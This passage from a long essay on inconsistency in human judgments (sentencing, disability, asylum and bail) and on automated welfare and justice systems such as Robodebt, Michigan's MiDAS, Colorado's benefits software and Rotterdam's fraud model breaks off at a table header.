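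So an institution can reduce noise with written rules and no software, if it can get its judges to accept them. The figures in months and percentages also imply that sentences grew longer as judges became more consistent. If 4.9 months was 17% of the average sentence, that average was about 29 months, and the same calculation puts the later average at about 35 months.

### Disability and asylum judges

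Experiments with identical files are rare, so researchers usually have to work with real decisions on different cases. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by the office that audits the government for Congress, covers 3.3 million decisions made from 2007 to 2015 by US Social Security Administration judges, who hear appeals from people refused disability benefits. The auditors used a statistical model to hold constant the claimant's age and impairment, the hearing office, the state's unemployment rate and other factors, and estimated how often different judges would allow the same typical claim. A strict judge (at the 5th percentile) would allow it 42% of the time, and a generous one (at the 95th percentile) 88% of the time.

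Differences between cases and offices explain only a small part of the gap, which was 55 points before the adjustments and 46 after. The agency's records do not measure how severe an impairment is or how much work the person can still do, either of which could easily decide a claim. But the agency generally assigns cases to judges at random within each office's area, so every judge should get a similar mix of severe and mild impairments.

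The average allowance rate fell from 70% in 2008 to 55% in 2015, while the unadjusted gap between strict and generous judges stayed about the same. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have missed the fall, which affected many thousands of claimants.

The differences in American immigration courts are larger. TRAC, a nonprofit research project, publishes a report on each immigration judge who has decided enough asylum cases. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) covers the six years to August 2025. In the San Francisco court, one judge granted 4.8% of applications and another granted 97.1%. In New York, the rates ranged from 2.6% to 92.4%.

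These figures are informative only because judges in the same court should receive similar cases. The agency that runs the courts says it assigns cases within each court at random. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) explains that if it does, each judge will in time see about the same proportion of strong applications, so the merits of the cases cannot account for a large gap between judges. Chance cannot account for it either, because TRAC leaves out judges with fewer than 100 decisions, and over 100 decisions a judge inclined to grant half of all applications would typically stray from 50% by only about 5 points.

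If the two San Francisco judges did receive equivalent cases, they would have reached opposite results in at least 92% of them, the smallest share that could produce such different grant rates. But similar rates do not show that judges agree. Two judges who each grant half of their applications might agree about every applicant or about none. Grant rates therefore reveal level noise but can completely miss pattern noise, which made up most of the noise in the 1974 experiment.

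Nor does random assignment identify the better judge. It allows the inference that some applicants won or lost because of who heard them, without showing which applicants, or whether the strict judge or the generous one was closer to the law. TRAC gives several further warnings:

- Some judges now handle specialised dockets, so their cases differ from their colleagues'.
- Courts in different cities cannot fairly be compared, because applicants' nationalities and their access to lawyers differ. Three judges in Omaha each refused between 86% and 92% of applications in the six years to September 2024, and six in Concord, California, refused between 2% and 25%, but they may have seen very different cases.
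- Large courts tend to have wider gaps, because one extreme judge is enough to widen the range. San Francisco had 50 judges in the 2024 figures. (Size is not everything, though. El Paso and Tucson had five judges each, with gaps of 66 and 16 points.)

The six-year period also complicates the comparison, because the national asylum grant rate fell from 38.2% in August 2024 to 19.2% a year later. A judge who joined the court near the end of the period could look much stricter than one who left near the beginning, even if the two would have agreed about every file. Timing is unlikely to explain a gap of 92 points, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole gap to temperament.

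### The New York bail study

These studies all measure disagreement, but a judge who decides whether to jail a defendant before trial is also making a prediction, so researchers can test whether a model would predict better. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors, did this with records from New York. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote a year later that the model had separated high-risk from low-risk defendants better than the judges did. By jailing the riskiest people first, the city could in principle have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine-tenths of the jail population, would have benefited most.

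This figure comes from a simulation, and nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done, just as nobody knew whether the refused loan applicants would have repaid. If a model recommends releasing 20 jailed defendants and predicts that two will offend, no record exists to check that prediction. The judges may have jailed some of them for a reason missing from the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom, so the true number might be ten.

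Researchers can partly solve this problem by using disagreement between judges. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and researchers can see what those people did. Among the defendants whom lenient judges released, researchers can use the model to choose more to jail, then compare the outcome with strict judges' results. This works only if both kinds of judge receive similar cases, and it can't show what defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail would have done if released.

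Later writing on the study has focused on the judges' errors. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), a post on the Blog of the APA, Sunstein says that the strictest judges were not strict only with the riskiest defendants. They could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2% as many people. In a journal article of the same title and year, Sunstein names two biases that comparison with algorithms has revealed in bail judges: "Current Offense Bias", which concerns the defendant's current charge, and "Mugshot Bias", which concerns the defendant's photograph. On this account, a model can help identify judges' errors even if it never decides a case.

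The bail result applies to a trained predictor with a clear objective. Extending the 42% figure to decisions such as asylum would be a mistake, because there a court has to interpret a legal standard and no later event shows whether it was right.

### Amodei and the impartial application of law

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks whether AI could improve the legal system "by making decisions and processes more impartial". He writes that attempts to make law fully mechanical have failed because the world is too messy for formulas. Legal systems have relied instead on imprecise criteria such as "cruel and unusual punishment", which people must interpret and often apply with bias, favouritism or arbitrariness. "Smart contracts", programs that carry out agreements automatically in cryptocurrencies, did not change this, he says, because ordinary code isn't smart enough to judge much of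 interest.

His proposal is modest. AI would at least help people make decisions, and it might also monitor courts and police for violations of fundamental rights. He considers worries about discrimination by AI justified, and he is much less confident about these ideas than about what AI can do for biology. In January 2026 he published a sequel about AI's dangers. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he believes that governments, companies and the public vastly underestimate the risks, but he expects humanity to manage the transition.

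Amodei's 2024 argument relies on AI being able to make fuzzy judgments in a "repeatable" way. Repeatability would address the noise that Partridge and Eldridge found, but not favouritism that the model had learned and applied every time. His argument therefore also depends on his hope that researchers will learn to look inside a model for hidden biases. In a reply to Amodei's essay, Thomson Reuters objected that impartiality alone does not guarantee justice, citing *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which Thurgood Marshall challenged decades of precedent on racial segregation in schools.

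### Disagreement that the law permits

Some of the variation that critics call noise may be legitimate. Social Security officials told GAO that the gap between disability judges did not surprise them. Difficult appeals often have no clear answer, and the law gives judges independence to decide them. The agency also made 49% of its decisions at the later stages of its procedure in 2014, up from 29% in 2000. At these stages, someone has to judge whether the claimant can still do their old job or any other.

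A more recent review gives this defence some support. SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) looked at 1,062 disability judges, whose allowance rates ranged from 6% to 95%. Two judges in the same office had rates of 91% and 21%. The inspectors examined the 12 judges with the highest rates and the 12 with the lowest, and reported that the agency's Appeals Council had found their decisions generally accurate. They concluded that an extreme rate is not in itself a sign of error.

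The Council counts a decision as "accurate" if substantial evidence supports it and the judge made no legal error and did not abuse their discretion. On a borderline claim, both an award and a refusal could meet that standard. The Council had also reviewed very few decisions by some of the judges, in one case only two. Another part of the agency had looked closely at samples from 12 of the 24 judges and found problems, including findings without enough evidence. The review is a good reason not to call a judge with a 21% allowance rate incompetent, but it does much less to explain to a claimant why another judge would probably have allowed the same claim.

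Kahneman and his co-authors accept part of this objection. Hai-Jew quotes them as saying that the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", since it is hard to speak of error without a true value. They also write that the acceptable amount of disagreement is a matter of judgment. But they maintain that noise is undesirable even when a decision involves a trade-off between values. The case for consistency in criminal sentencing or asylum decisions therefore has to rest on equal treatment, and the arithmetic in the table of injured workers does not apply to such decisions.

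The 1974 experiment gives a reason to doubt that principled disagreement explains most of the variation. Partridge and Eldridge prepared the last ten reports in two versions that differed in one respect, such as whether the defendant was addicted to heroin or had pleaded guilty. Judges disagreed about how to treat some of these features, but this disagreement had no noticeable effect on how far apart their sentences were. Even if the judges had agreed on those points, a defendant's sentence would still have depended heavily on which judge imposed it.

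A model could end the disagreement by applying the same reading of the standard to every applicant, but someone would have to choose that reading.

### Consistency imposed for a purpose

American immigration judges granted asylum to 771 people in June 2026. According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), they refused 94.1% of the cases they decided that month, granted asylum in 5.5% and gave another form of relief in the rest.

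During the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, 279 immigration judges were dismissed or resigned, equal to about 38% of the 735 in post at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Under President Biden, about 5% had left each year. The Trump administration hired 192 new judges in 2026, and 53 temporary ones joined them. Fewer than half of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in the 2026 fiscal year had been serving before President Trump took office.

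The evidence does not support attributing the refusals to the dismissals alone. The grant rate had already fallen from over 50% to 32% under Biden. Refusals also rose among judges who kept their jobs. TRAC followed 130 who decided asylum cases throughout 2021 to 2026, and three-quarters of them refused a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, by 33 percentage points on average. Some may have feared dismissal, but they were also applying current immigration policy to a different set of cases. TRAC notes that detention, nationality and access to a lawyer all affect the results, and the published rates do not separate these influences.

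Whatever the causes, the courts have probably become more consistent. If judges grant a share *p* of all cases, and cases are assigned at random, two randomly chosen judges can disagree about at most 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the cases. That limit fell from about 47% at the August 2024 grant rate to about 10% at the June 2026 rate. The courts of 2026 would therefore do well in a noise audit, but a court that refused every applicant would get a perfect result. Judging whether the courts have improved requires a view about which applicants deserve asylum.

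How easily a government can bring about this kind of uniformity depends partly on the judges' legal position. Disability judges are exempt from performance evaluations, and their agency generally has to show an independent board good cause before disciplining them. Immigration judges work inside the Department of Justice, which enforces the law they apply. Even there, changing the bench took many months and left evidence, since reporters counted termination notices and TRAC could chart each judge's record year by year. A quarter of the 130 long-serving judges did not increase their refusals.

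If a single model had decided these cases, an administration could have changed its instructions in an afternoon without dismissing anyone, and the whole system would have changed at once. However, an outsider with access to both versions could have run all the June files through each and counted how many refusals the change caused, which nobody can do with the 130 judges. Without that access, the outsider would know only that refusals had risen, and would have no individual judges' records to compare.

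## The view that institutions, not models, must answer for decisions

The institution that owns a model decides whether outsiders may run case files through it, which old versions to keep, what to put in a refusal letter and who handles complaints. Some scholars therefore treat auditability as a property of the whole arrangement around a decision: who holds the data, who may test the system and who must answer when something goes wrong. On this view, if outsiders could test a model but never do, the people it turns down are no better off than if an official had refused them.

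In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan reject a common defence of models, that people are hard to understand too. This defence compares a model with one person, but institutions rarely let one person decide as they like about jobs, credit or benefits. They use written rules, several officials and procedures for challenging decisions because individual officials are inconsistent and opaque. The chapter quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who points out that institutions require officials to give reasons without expecting an accurate account of their thinking. On this view, the experiments that Kleinberg and colleagues cite, in which people misjudge their own motives, are a reason to keep the procedures. An agency that replaces its officials with a model and drops the procedures loses a protection that did not depend on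 officials understanding themselves.

Narayanan has since gone further, arguing in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026) that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people. When Kentucky gave judges risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, white defendants gained more than Black ones. The scores were no more racially biased than the judges' own discretion had been. But judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, which an audit of the scores alone would have missed.

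*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* argues that legitimacy comes before fairness, because legitimacy determines whether a system should have power over people at all, while fairness concerns how it should use that power. An audit that finds equal error rates may therefore make a system look acceptable when nobody should be running it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan demand legitimacy only of some systems. A bank that blocks suspicious card payments bears most of the cost of its own mistakes, so it hardly needs an appeals procedure. Appeals matter more at welfare agencies, because their mistakes harm people who have nowhere else to apply.

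### How programmers changed the rules in Colorado

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) makes the legal version of the argument. American administrative law has two sets of safeguards. When an agency decides about one person, that person is entitled to notice and a hearing. When it makes a rule for many people, the public can usually comment on a draft. Citron argues that software both decides individual cases and makes rules, without either set of safeguards. Programmers often alter a policy when they translate it into code, and nobody publishes the altered version.

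Her main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, a set of coded rules that the state launched in September 2004. By April 2007, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that appeared in no law. Another violated Colorado law by stopping food stamps for people with past drug problems. Other errors gave food stamps to students who worked too few hours to qualify. The system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

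Citron imagines a sixty-year-old woman who loses her flat, spends two weeks at her sister's house and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which could increase her food stamps. The software requires the caseworker to enter whether she is a "beggar", a question that neither federal nor state policy called for, and then classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood her stay with her sister, or a programmer may have written a rule that excludes everyone who stays with relatives. Nobody in the office can tell her which happened, because the system keeps no record of the facts and rules behind each result. She therefore would not know whether to ask for a hearing, the remedy for a mistaken fact, or for public consultation, the remedy for a new rule.

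### What a person can do about a refusal

A person can answer the reasons an official gives, even if those reasons are false. In Colorado, some notices said only "Eligibility Denied", and some people received dozens of notices that contradicted each other.

Automation can also make it harder to correct a fact. A borrower can tell a loan officer that the credit file contains an error, but an online form may have no place to say so. In 2005, Florida made people apply for benefits through a website that had them pick their status from a menu. The menu had no entry for a relative claiming on behalf of a child, although state law allowed such claims. Staff could not work around the omission, because the website was the only way to apply. The state agreed to change the website after a lawsuit.

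Appeals are formally available in both cases, but Citron worries that hearing officers tend to assume the computer is right, which psychologists call automation bias. The law disqualifies an officer who has a personal connection with a party, but not one who trusts software too much. An expert who could explain the code might overcome that trust, but under the 1976 case *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts decide how elaborate a hearing must be by weighing its cost against its likely benefit. If the expert would charge $60,000 and the claimant has lost $1,200 in food stamps, a court that compares only those two figures will refuse the expert. But if the same faulty rule has cost 2,000 people $1,200 each, the expert's evidence would recover $2.4 million. Citron wants courts to count everyone's losses, because a coding error, unlike one caseworker's slip, is repeated in every similar case.

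It is easier to hold someone responsible for a decision when a named official signed it. When software makes the decision, the agency, its programmers and the contractor can each blame the others, and it can seem that no one made it.

This comparison makes officials look somewhat better than they are. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan accept that bureaucracies can be as capricious as individuals and more dehumanising. Narayanan describes a Facebook moderator who wanted to remove a family photograph because its caption compared the white parents' Black child to a pet. Her manager refused, apparently because no rule covered an insult that depended on the picture and caption together.

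### Four national and state schemes

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the earnings benefit recipients reported with tax office records. Recipients reported income by the fortnight, but the tax records often covered a whole year. The program spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights, and the agency treated the difference as a debt unless the recipient could produce evidence of their actual fortnightly earnings.

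Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging gives her $1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the calculation shows an overpayment of

0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 a fortnight

or $5,850 in total. She actually owes nothing. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and people who move in and out of work are exactly the ones who claim unemployment benefits.

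Between 2015 and 2019, the government used averaging to claim more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Recipients began complaining publicly at the end of 2016. In 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The agency did not contest those rulings in court, but it kept using averaging until November 2019, when the government conceded in a Federal Court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato, that her debt had no legal basis.

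Over six years, Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The scandal was only partly a failure of an algorithm, though people often describe it that way. The tax office used a trained predictive model to help select parents for investigation, and the Dutch data protection authority criticised it for using nationality. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates welfare algorithms, notes that the extent of the model's role remains unclear. Much of the harm came later, when officials demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small mistake or an unpaid contribution. The country's highest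 administrative court accepted this practice until 2019. Parents and their lawyers fought it for years before journalists and members of parliament took it up.

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS, an automated system, to decide claims without human oversight, and laid off many of its staff. The agency wrongly accused 40,000 people of fraud, according to *Automated Stategraft* by Kohl, a law professor who represented some of them. She also writes that 93% of more than 60,000 fraud findings were wrong, which would mean about 56,000 false accusations, not 40,000. The 93% rate probably comes from an early review that found about 20,000 of the errors.

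In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which reached a federal appeals court in 2019, claimants described a mistake much like the Australian one. MiDAS spread earnings evenly over a quarter and flagged people who had truthfully reported no income in some of the weeks. It then sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer used, and recorded a failure to reply as fraud. The penalty was four times the benefit, on top of repayment, so someone who had received $10,000 got a bill for $50,000 plus interest. The agency often mailed its decision to an old address, and the decision became final if the person did not appeal within 30 days.

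The agency's penalty fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. Kohl writes that the state knew what the program was doing. The vendor said the program was working as the state intended, and that officials said "maybe you should turn it off now" only after newspapers had made it a big enough issue.

**South Africa.** The government introduced a monthly grant for people with no income in May 2020. Legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes what followed in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Regulations of April 2022 allowed only online applications and often made the result of an automated check final. The check could count any bank deposit as income, even a loan or money that the applicant was holding for someone else. Appeals were online too. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million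 in 2022, when the government's own estimate of the target group was about 18.3 million. (That fall does not measure how many people the system refused by mistake, because the government had changed the conditions as well as the method of checking them.)

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, went to court in July 2023. In January 2025, the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal listed the case for 25 August 2026, so the High Court's judgment may not be final. Gaffley considers automated decisions lawful if someone monitors them for compliance with the constitution, and he does not read the judgment as a ban on them.

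### Faults in the code and faults in the plan

One way to separate the faults is to ask whether the harm would have happened if the program had done exactly what its owners wanted.

| Scheme | Fault in the software | Fault in the policy | Fault of officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Over 900 rules that departed from policy | Little: many of the written rules were sound | Launched without adequate testing and were slow to repair errors |
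| Australia | Little: it averaged as designed | Averaging, with the burden of proof on recipients | Continued after losing at the tribunal |
| Netherlands | Used nationality to help select parents | Full repayment for small mistakes | Treated mistakes as fraud |
| Michigan | Inferred fraud from averages and silence | Penalty of 400% and a strict time limit | Let it run while penalties piled up |
| South Africa | Little: it checked bank deposits as instructed | Deposits counted as income, online applications only | Relied on the results with few routes of challenge |

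Colorado is the only clear case of programmers failing to carry out a policy. Australia's program would have passed an audit against its specification. This is strong evidence for the institutional view, because the decisive errors were choices that people made before anyone wrote the code, or refused to reconsider afterwards.

Still, the software contributed to the harm. Averaging a year's income and sending a letter costs almost nothing, whereas a caseworker who has to telephone an employer can pursue only so many people. Michigan's agency decided more fraud cases with MiDAS in two years than it had in either of the previous two decades. Harsh rules and careless officials existed before automation, but the cost of staff had limited the damage they could do.

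### Tests that nobody ran

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of fraud. Each year the city investigated the highest-ranked recipients, 1,000 on average. Investigators went into some of their homes, where they searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

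The program came with a script for checking whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scores. Rotterdam's handbook for its data scientists did not mention the script, and the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had not used it. Lighthouse Reports' later account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, also says the city told its journalists that it had never run such code. However, the city said that it had suspended the model after "similar internal assessments" found bias that it could not remove. So officials did look for bias in some way, but they relied on the model for about four years without running the ready-made test.

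CNAF, the French agency that pays family and housing benefits, confirmed to the same journalists that it had never audited its model for bias. Campaigners have taken it to court, claiming that the model discriminates against people with disabilities and low incomes. The lack of an audit does not prove their claim, but it means CNAF had no bias audit of its own to cite in response.

An owner can also choose which test to run. Narayanan observes that companies selling software to screen job applicants tend to advertise that it has passed a bias audit. As far as he knows, none has let independent researchers check whether its product predicts how well people do the job. In one of the few outside tests, journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind a candidate in a video, and the candidate's score rose sharply.

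### Whether the records revealed the faults

Defenders of automation can answer that we know so much about these failures because software leaves records. Narayanan, though critical of algorithmic fairness as a field, grants that bias is relatively straightforward to measure in a centralised automated system and much harder to measure when decisions are spread across many people.

The Rotterdam case supports this reply. Once the journalists had the model, they ran a matched-pair test on every person in the file. They made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. Nobody could have run this test on the caseworkers. The journalists found that being a woman, a parent, young or a poor speaker of Dutch went with higher scores. The city's own documents showed that the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than picking names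 at random.

But the journalists needed nearly two years to get the material, and Rotterdam was the only one of the dozens of cities they contacted to hand over so much. The city refused to release the training data, then accidentally included it in a file of charts. It also withheld, on privacy grounds, the results that would have shown whether the model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. The city's own Court of Audit had already warned that using fluency in Dutch might lead to discrimination.

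In the other cases, people who had lost money generally noticed the fault before anyone analysed the system. Colorado's errors led to newspaper reports and a class action. Citron later made a public-records request for the full tables of rules but received only the state's notes on its corrections, which she used to count the incorrect rules. These notes are a good example of what software can add, since no agency has a dated list of every misunderstanding its caseworkers have had about the law. They also show how slowly a known fault can disappear. A Denver newspaper reported the wrongful treatment of cancer patients in May 2005, and the state did not correct the rule until March 2007, though Mullainathan would expect such a repair to be easy.

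Some of the most revealing records in the Australian and Dutch cases came from government lawyers, and officials would have learned little more by testing the software. A royal commission reported in 2023 that Australian government lawyers had advised in 2014, before Robodebt began, that income averaging did not fit the law. In the Netherlands, a lawyer inside the tax office wrote in 2017 that the office had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her memo became public only in 2020.

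Human-run schemes do leave fewer traces in some respects. In 1984, a Dutch welfare office cut off Albine Grumböck, a single mother, because a neighbour who worked there had been secretly noting a male friend's visits. She won in court, but nobody knows how many others lost their benefits in this way and did not sue. Amsterdam learned which groups its caseworkers wrongly flagged only because it was building a model to take over their work.

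Yet institutions can measure human decisions when someone requires them to. Colorado's routine checks of food stamp decisions revealed more than its new automated system did, because they produced error rates from both before and after the launch. The rate was about 2.9% before the launch and 7.4% in the year after, when the national average was 5.5%.

Automation has a clearer advantage in finding everyone affected by the same error. Once Australia had conceded that averaging was unlawful, it could search for every debt that depended on it, and in 2020 it promised to refund 470,000 of them, whether or not people had appealed. If hundreds of officials had each made their own mistakes, somebody would have had to reopen the files one at a time. Michigan could also work out whom it had wronged, and could have cancelled their debts. It apologised and settled several lawsuits, but it has kept collecting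 from people whose decisions became final when they missed the deadline to appeal, including some who never received the letter.

### What Citron would require

Citron thinks automation could remove persistent human errors, and she wants agencies to keep using it. She proposes that their systems record the facts and rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. Under her proposal, vendors would publish their code, with exceptions for matters such as aviation security. Independent policy experts would write test cases with correct answers, and agencies would run them before launch and after every policy change. She also suggests boards where the public can comment on a system's design.

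Such test cases would have caught many errors. The case of the woman with half a year's work would have exposed Robodebt's flaw immediately, because the program would have returned $5,850 where the expert had written zero. Getting an agency to act on the result is harder. Australia's tribunal had in effect supplied that test case in 2017, but the scheme ran for two more years.

Money is the main practical obstacle. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think agencies could often add proper safeguards but are reluctant to, because the safeguards would reduce the savings that led them to automate. Narayanan adds that activists have found it much easier to get institutions to correct statistical disparities than to provide explanations and appeals, which need staff. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) raises a more basic objection. It argues that legislatures gave agencies their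 enormous power because they expected them to respond expertly to changing conditions, and that an agency weakens its claim to that power when it produces decisions nobody can understand.

Agencies still face pressure to automate. Ho, Martin and colleagues, in *Evaluation as Due Process*, describe understaffed American state agencies that are trying out AI in benefits programs. One agency claimed that its system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules". Citron could at least ask Colorado for the rules its programmers had written, but an agency whose system learned its rules from examples may have no written rules to provide.

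## The view that rule-following systems entrench existing rules

An agency could pass all of Citron's test cases and still apply a policy that no longer makes sense. Some legal scholars worry about this because they expect software to follow rules faithfully and to make those rules harder to change.

Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, distinguish two ideals that every legal system mixes. "Equitable justice" is discretionary moral judgment about the case at hand, while "codified justice" favours standardisation over discretion. They see virtue in both but expect AI to push courts towards codified justice, because AI is cheap and consistent and at least looks impartial. They think the effect will be greatest in criminal cases and appeals, where people often value moral judgment most.

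They also expect the shift to reinforce itself. In some American law, a killing is murder only if the killer had a "malignant heart". If software could judge the measurable parts of a murder case accurately, this requirement would start to seem expensive and inconvenient, because only a person could assess it. Legislators might then replace it with something software can check. Courts could stop considering a defendant's remorse in sentencing in the same way, since few datasets record it.

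This is a forecast, and the trend it describes began before AI. Re and Solow-Niederman acknowledge that the law had already sharply limited mercy in sentencing and juries' power to acquit people who had plainly broken the law. Something similar may be happening in welfare, however. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* summarises a study by Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi of the system Peru uses to decide which households are poor enough for support. They argue that such systems change how a government defines a social problem as well as how it delivers a policy, because officials must turn poverty into data before the software can classify anyone.

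### Rules that outlive their circumstances

Suppose that, by law, anyone who "shares a household" receives a lower housing benefit. A programmer has to define that phrase, and defines it as having another adult registered at the same address. This works well for years. Then a flood destroys 400 homes, many claimants take in their neighbours, and the program cuts the claimants' benefit. An official working from the original words could have decided that a neighbour who stays for six weeks is a guest and doesn't share the household.

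Hildebrandt (2020) argues in *Code-Driven Law* that code "scales the past" and "freezes the future" because a computer can apply a term only if someone has fixed its scope in advance. Written law leaves many terms open, such as "good faith", so a court can work out what they require after something unexpected has happened.

The programmer could add an exception for floods. Hildebrandt accepts that programmers can keep adding rules for other conditions, but she thinks the rules will always lag behind events, because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. She also doesn't think that adding a trained predictor solves the problem, since someone still has to set the score at which the program acts.

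Her argument is strongest when code replaces a standard. A fixed rule, such as a $2,000 savings limit, is just as rigid on paper as in code, and an official can't reinterpret it after a flood. Language models may avoid part of the objection because they can read the original wording, although Patel and colleagues found that the models occasionally treat a standard as a fixed rule.

Even a precise rule can leave more room for choice than it seems to. Crootof (2019), in *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, describes an experiment by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues in which programmers wrote software to issue speeding tickets. For the same driving, programs written to follow the letter of the law issued 498 tickets on average, while those written to follow its intent issued 1.5. Ticket counts also varied widely among the letter-of-the-law programs, with a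 standard deviation of 453. The programmers disagreed about whether to penalise tiny excesses, how much to allow for sensor errors, and whether several violations close together counted as one. A police officer can make these choices differently next week, but a programmer's choice applies to every driver until someone rewrites the program.

Crootof calls the wider problem "technological–legal lock-in". Translating rules and procedures into algorithms makes them more permanent, which makes it harder for the law to evolve. She writes mainly about judges who work with AI assistants. Even if code is easy to edit, office routines and commercial interests grow up around it, and she suggests that these could form a "technological deep state" that resists a new government's policies. People may also forget that someone decided on the rules. Crootof compares coded rules to the highways and railway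 lines that some American communities built after 1948 to keep neighbourhoods segregated. The roads still keep them segregated, but people now describe the segregation as a result of choice.

A court's views change even if nobody plans it, because judges learn, retire and die, but software changes only if someone retrains it and pays for the work. Crootof doubts that having a human judge supervise the software would solve this problem. The judge's job would be to override it in exceptional cases, but when society comes to see a rule as unjust, the decisions in ordinary cases need to change.

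Lock-in is sometimes worth having. Societies deliberately make constitutions hard to amend, and Crootof accepts that they might want to protect other rules in the same way. She worries that today profit-seeking companies often choose what to lock in.

### Evidence that depends on where people looked

Developers can retrain a predictor on newer records, so it need not preserve a rule as one programmer worded it. But those records may depend on where the agency looked before. Hildebrandt asks what would happen if closer monitoring of some groups led to more charges against them than their actual share of offences would justify.

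A benefits agency covers two districts, North and South. Each has 10,000 claims, of which 500 (5%) are fraudulent. The agency can carry out 1,000 inspections a year, and its inspectors always recognise fraud. For historical reasons, it starts with 600 inspections in North and 400 in South. Each year, it moves 100 inspections to the district where it found more fraud.

| Year | Inspections in North | Inspections in South | Fraud found in North | Fraud found in South |
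|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 700 | 300 | 35 | 15 |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 900 | 100 | 45 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

By the fifth year, the agency's records show fraud only in North, and the fraud committed by 500 people in South goes undetected. The wrongful flag rate in North has risen from 6% to 10%, because inspectors now visit 950 of its 9,500 honest claimants instead of 570. The agency still finds 50 cases of fraud every year, so readers of its annual report would see no sign of a problem.

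The result depends on the assumption that the agency compares the number of frauds it finds and ignores how many inspections it took to find them. If it divided one by the other, it would get 5% in both districts and have no reason to move anybody. The way it reacts matters too. If it divided inspections in proportion to the fraud found, it would stay at 600 and 400, and the old inequality would persist without growing. (In practice, luck would make the split drift. If a district ever fell to zero inspections it would stay there, because nobody could find fraud in it.)

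A trained predictor can make the same mistake less visibly if its training data label every uninspected claim as honest. After the first year, those data would show 30 frauds among North's 10,000 claims and 20 among South's 10,000, so the predictor would rate claims in North as 50% riskier. Training it only on inspected claims would correct this, but only while some inspections still take place in South. A safer method is to choose some inspections at random each year. Outside information, such as tax records, would also weaken the feedback loop.

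### Learning from inconsistent decisions

A predictor trained on biased records is not always biased. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which an algorithm can correct the bias in people's decisions because those decisions were inconsistent.

In the model, a screener chooses between two types of job candidate for a test. Type 1 candidates pass with probability *p*₁, and Type 0 candidates pass with a lower probability, *p*₀. The screener gets a reward *r* if the person she picks passes, but she also gets a personal satisfaction *b* from picking Type 0. Finally, a random influence such as the weather or a sports result adds an amount *η*, which may be positive or negative, to the appeal of Type 1. She picks Type 1 when

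*r* *p*₁ + *η* > *r* *p*₀ + *b*

This happens on a share *q* of occasions, and Cowgill assumes *q* is at most half. If the decision-maker's bias outweighs the reward and nothing random influences her, she always picks Type 0. If random influences are strong enough, she sometimes picks Type 1 by accident, and the records then show how those candidates did.

An engineer trains a predictor on the records. As in the example of the two districts, the data do not distinguish people who failed the test from people who never took it. The predictor therefore learns a success rate of *q* *p*₁ for Type 1 and (1 − *q*) *p*₀ for Type 0, and from then on it always picks the type with the higher figure. That is Type 1 if

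*q* *p*₁ > (1 − *q*) *p*₀, which is the same as *q* > *p*₀ / (*p*₀ + *p*₁)

If Type 1 candidates pass 60% of the time and Type 0 candidates 30%, the threshold is one-third.

| How often the screener picks Type 1 | Learned rate, Type 1 | Learned rate, Type 0 | Predictor picks | Pass rate with screener | Pass rate with predictor |
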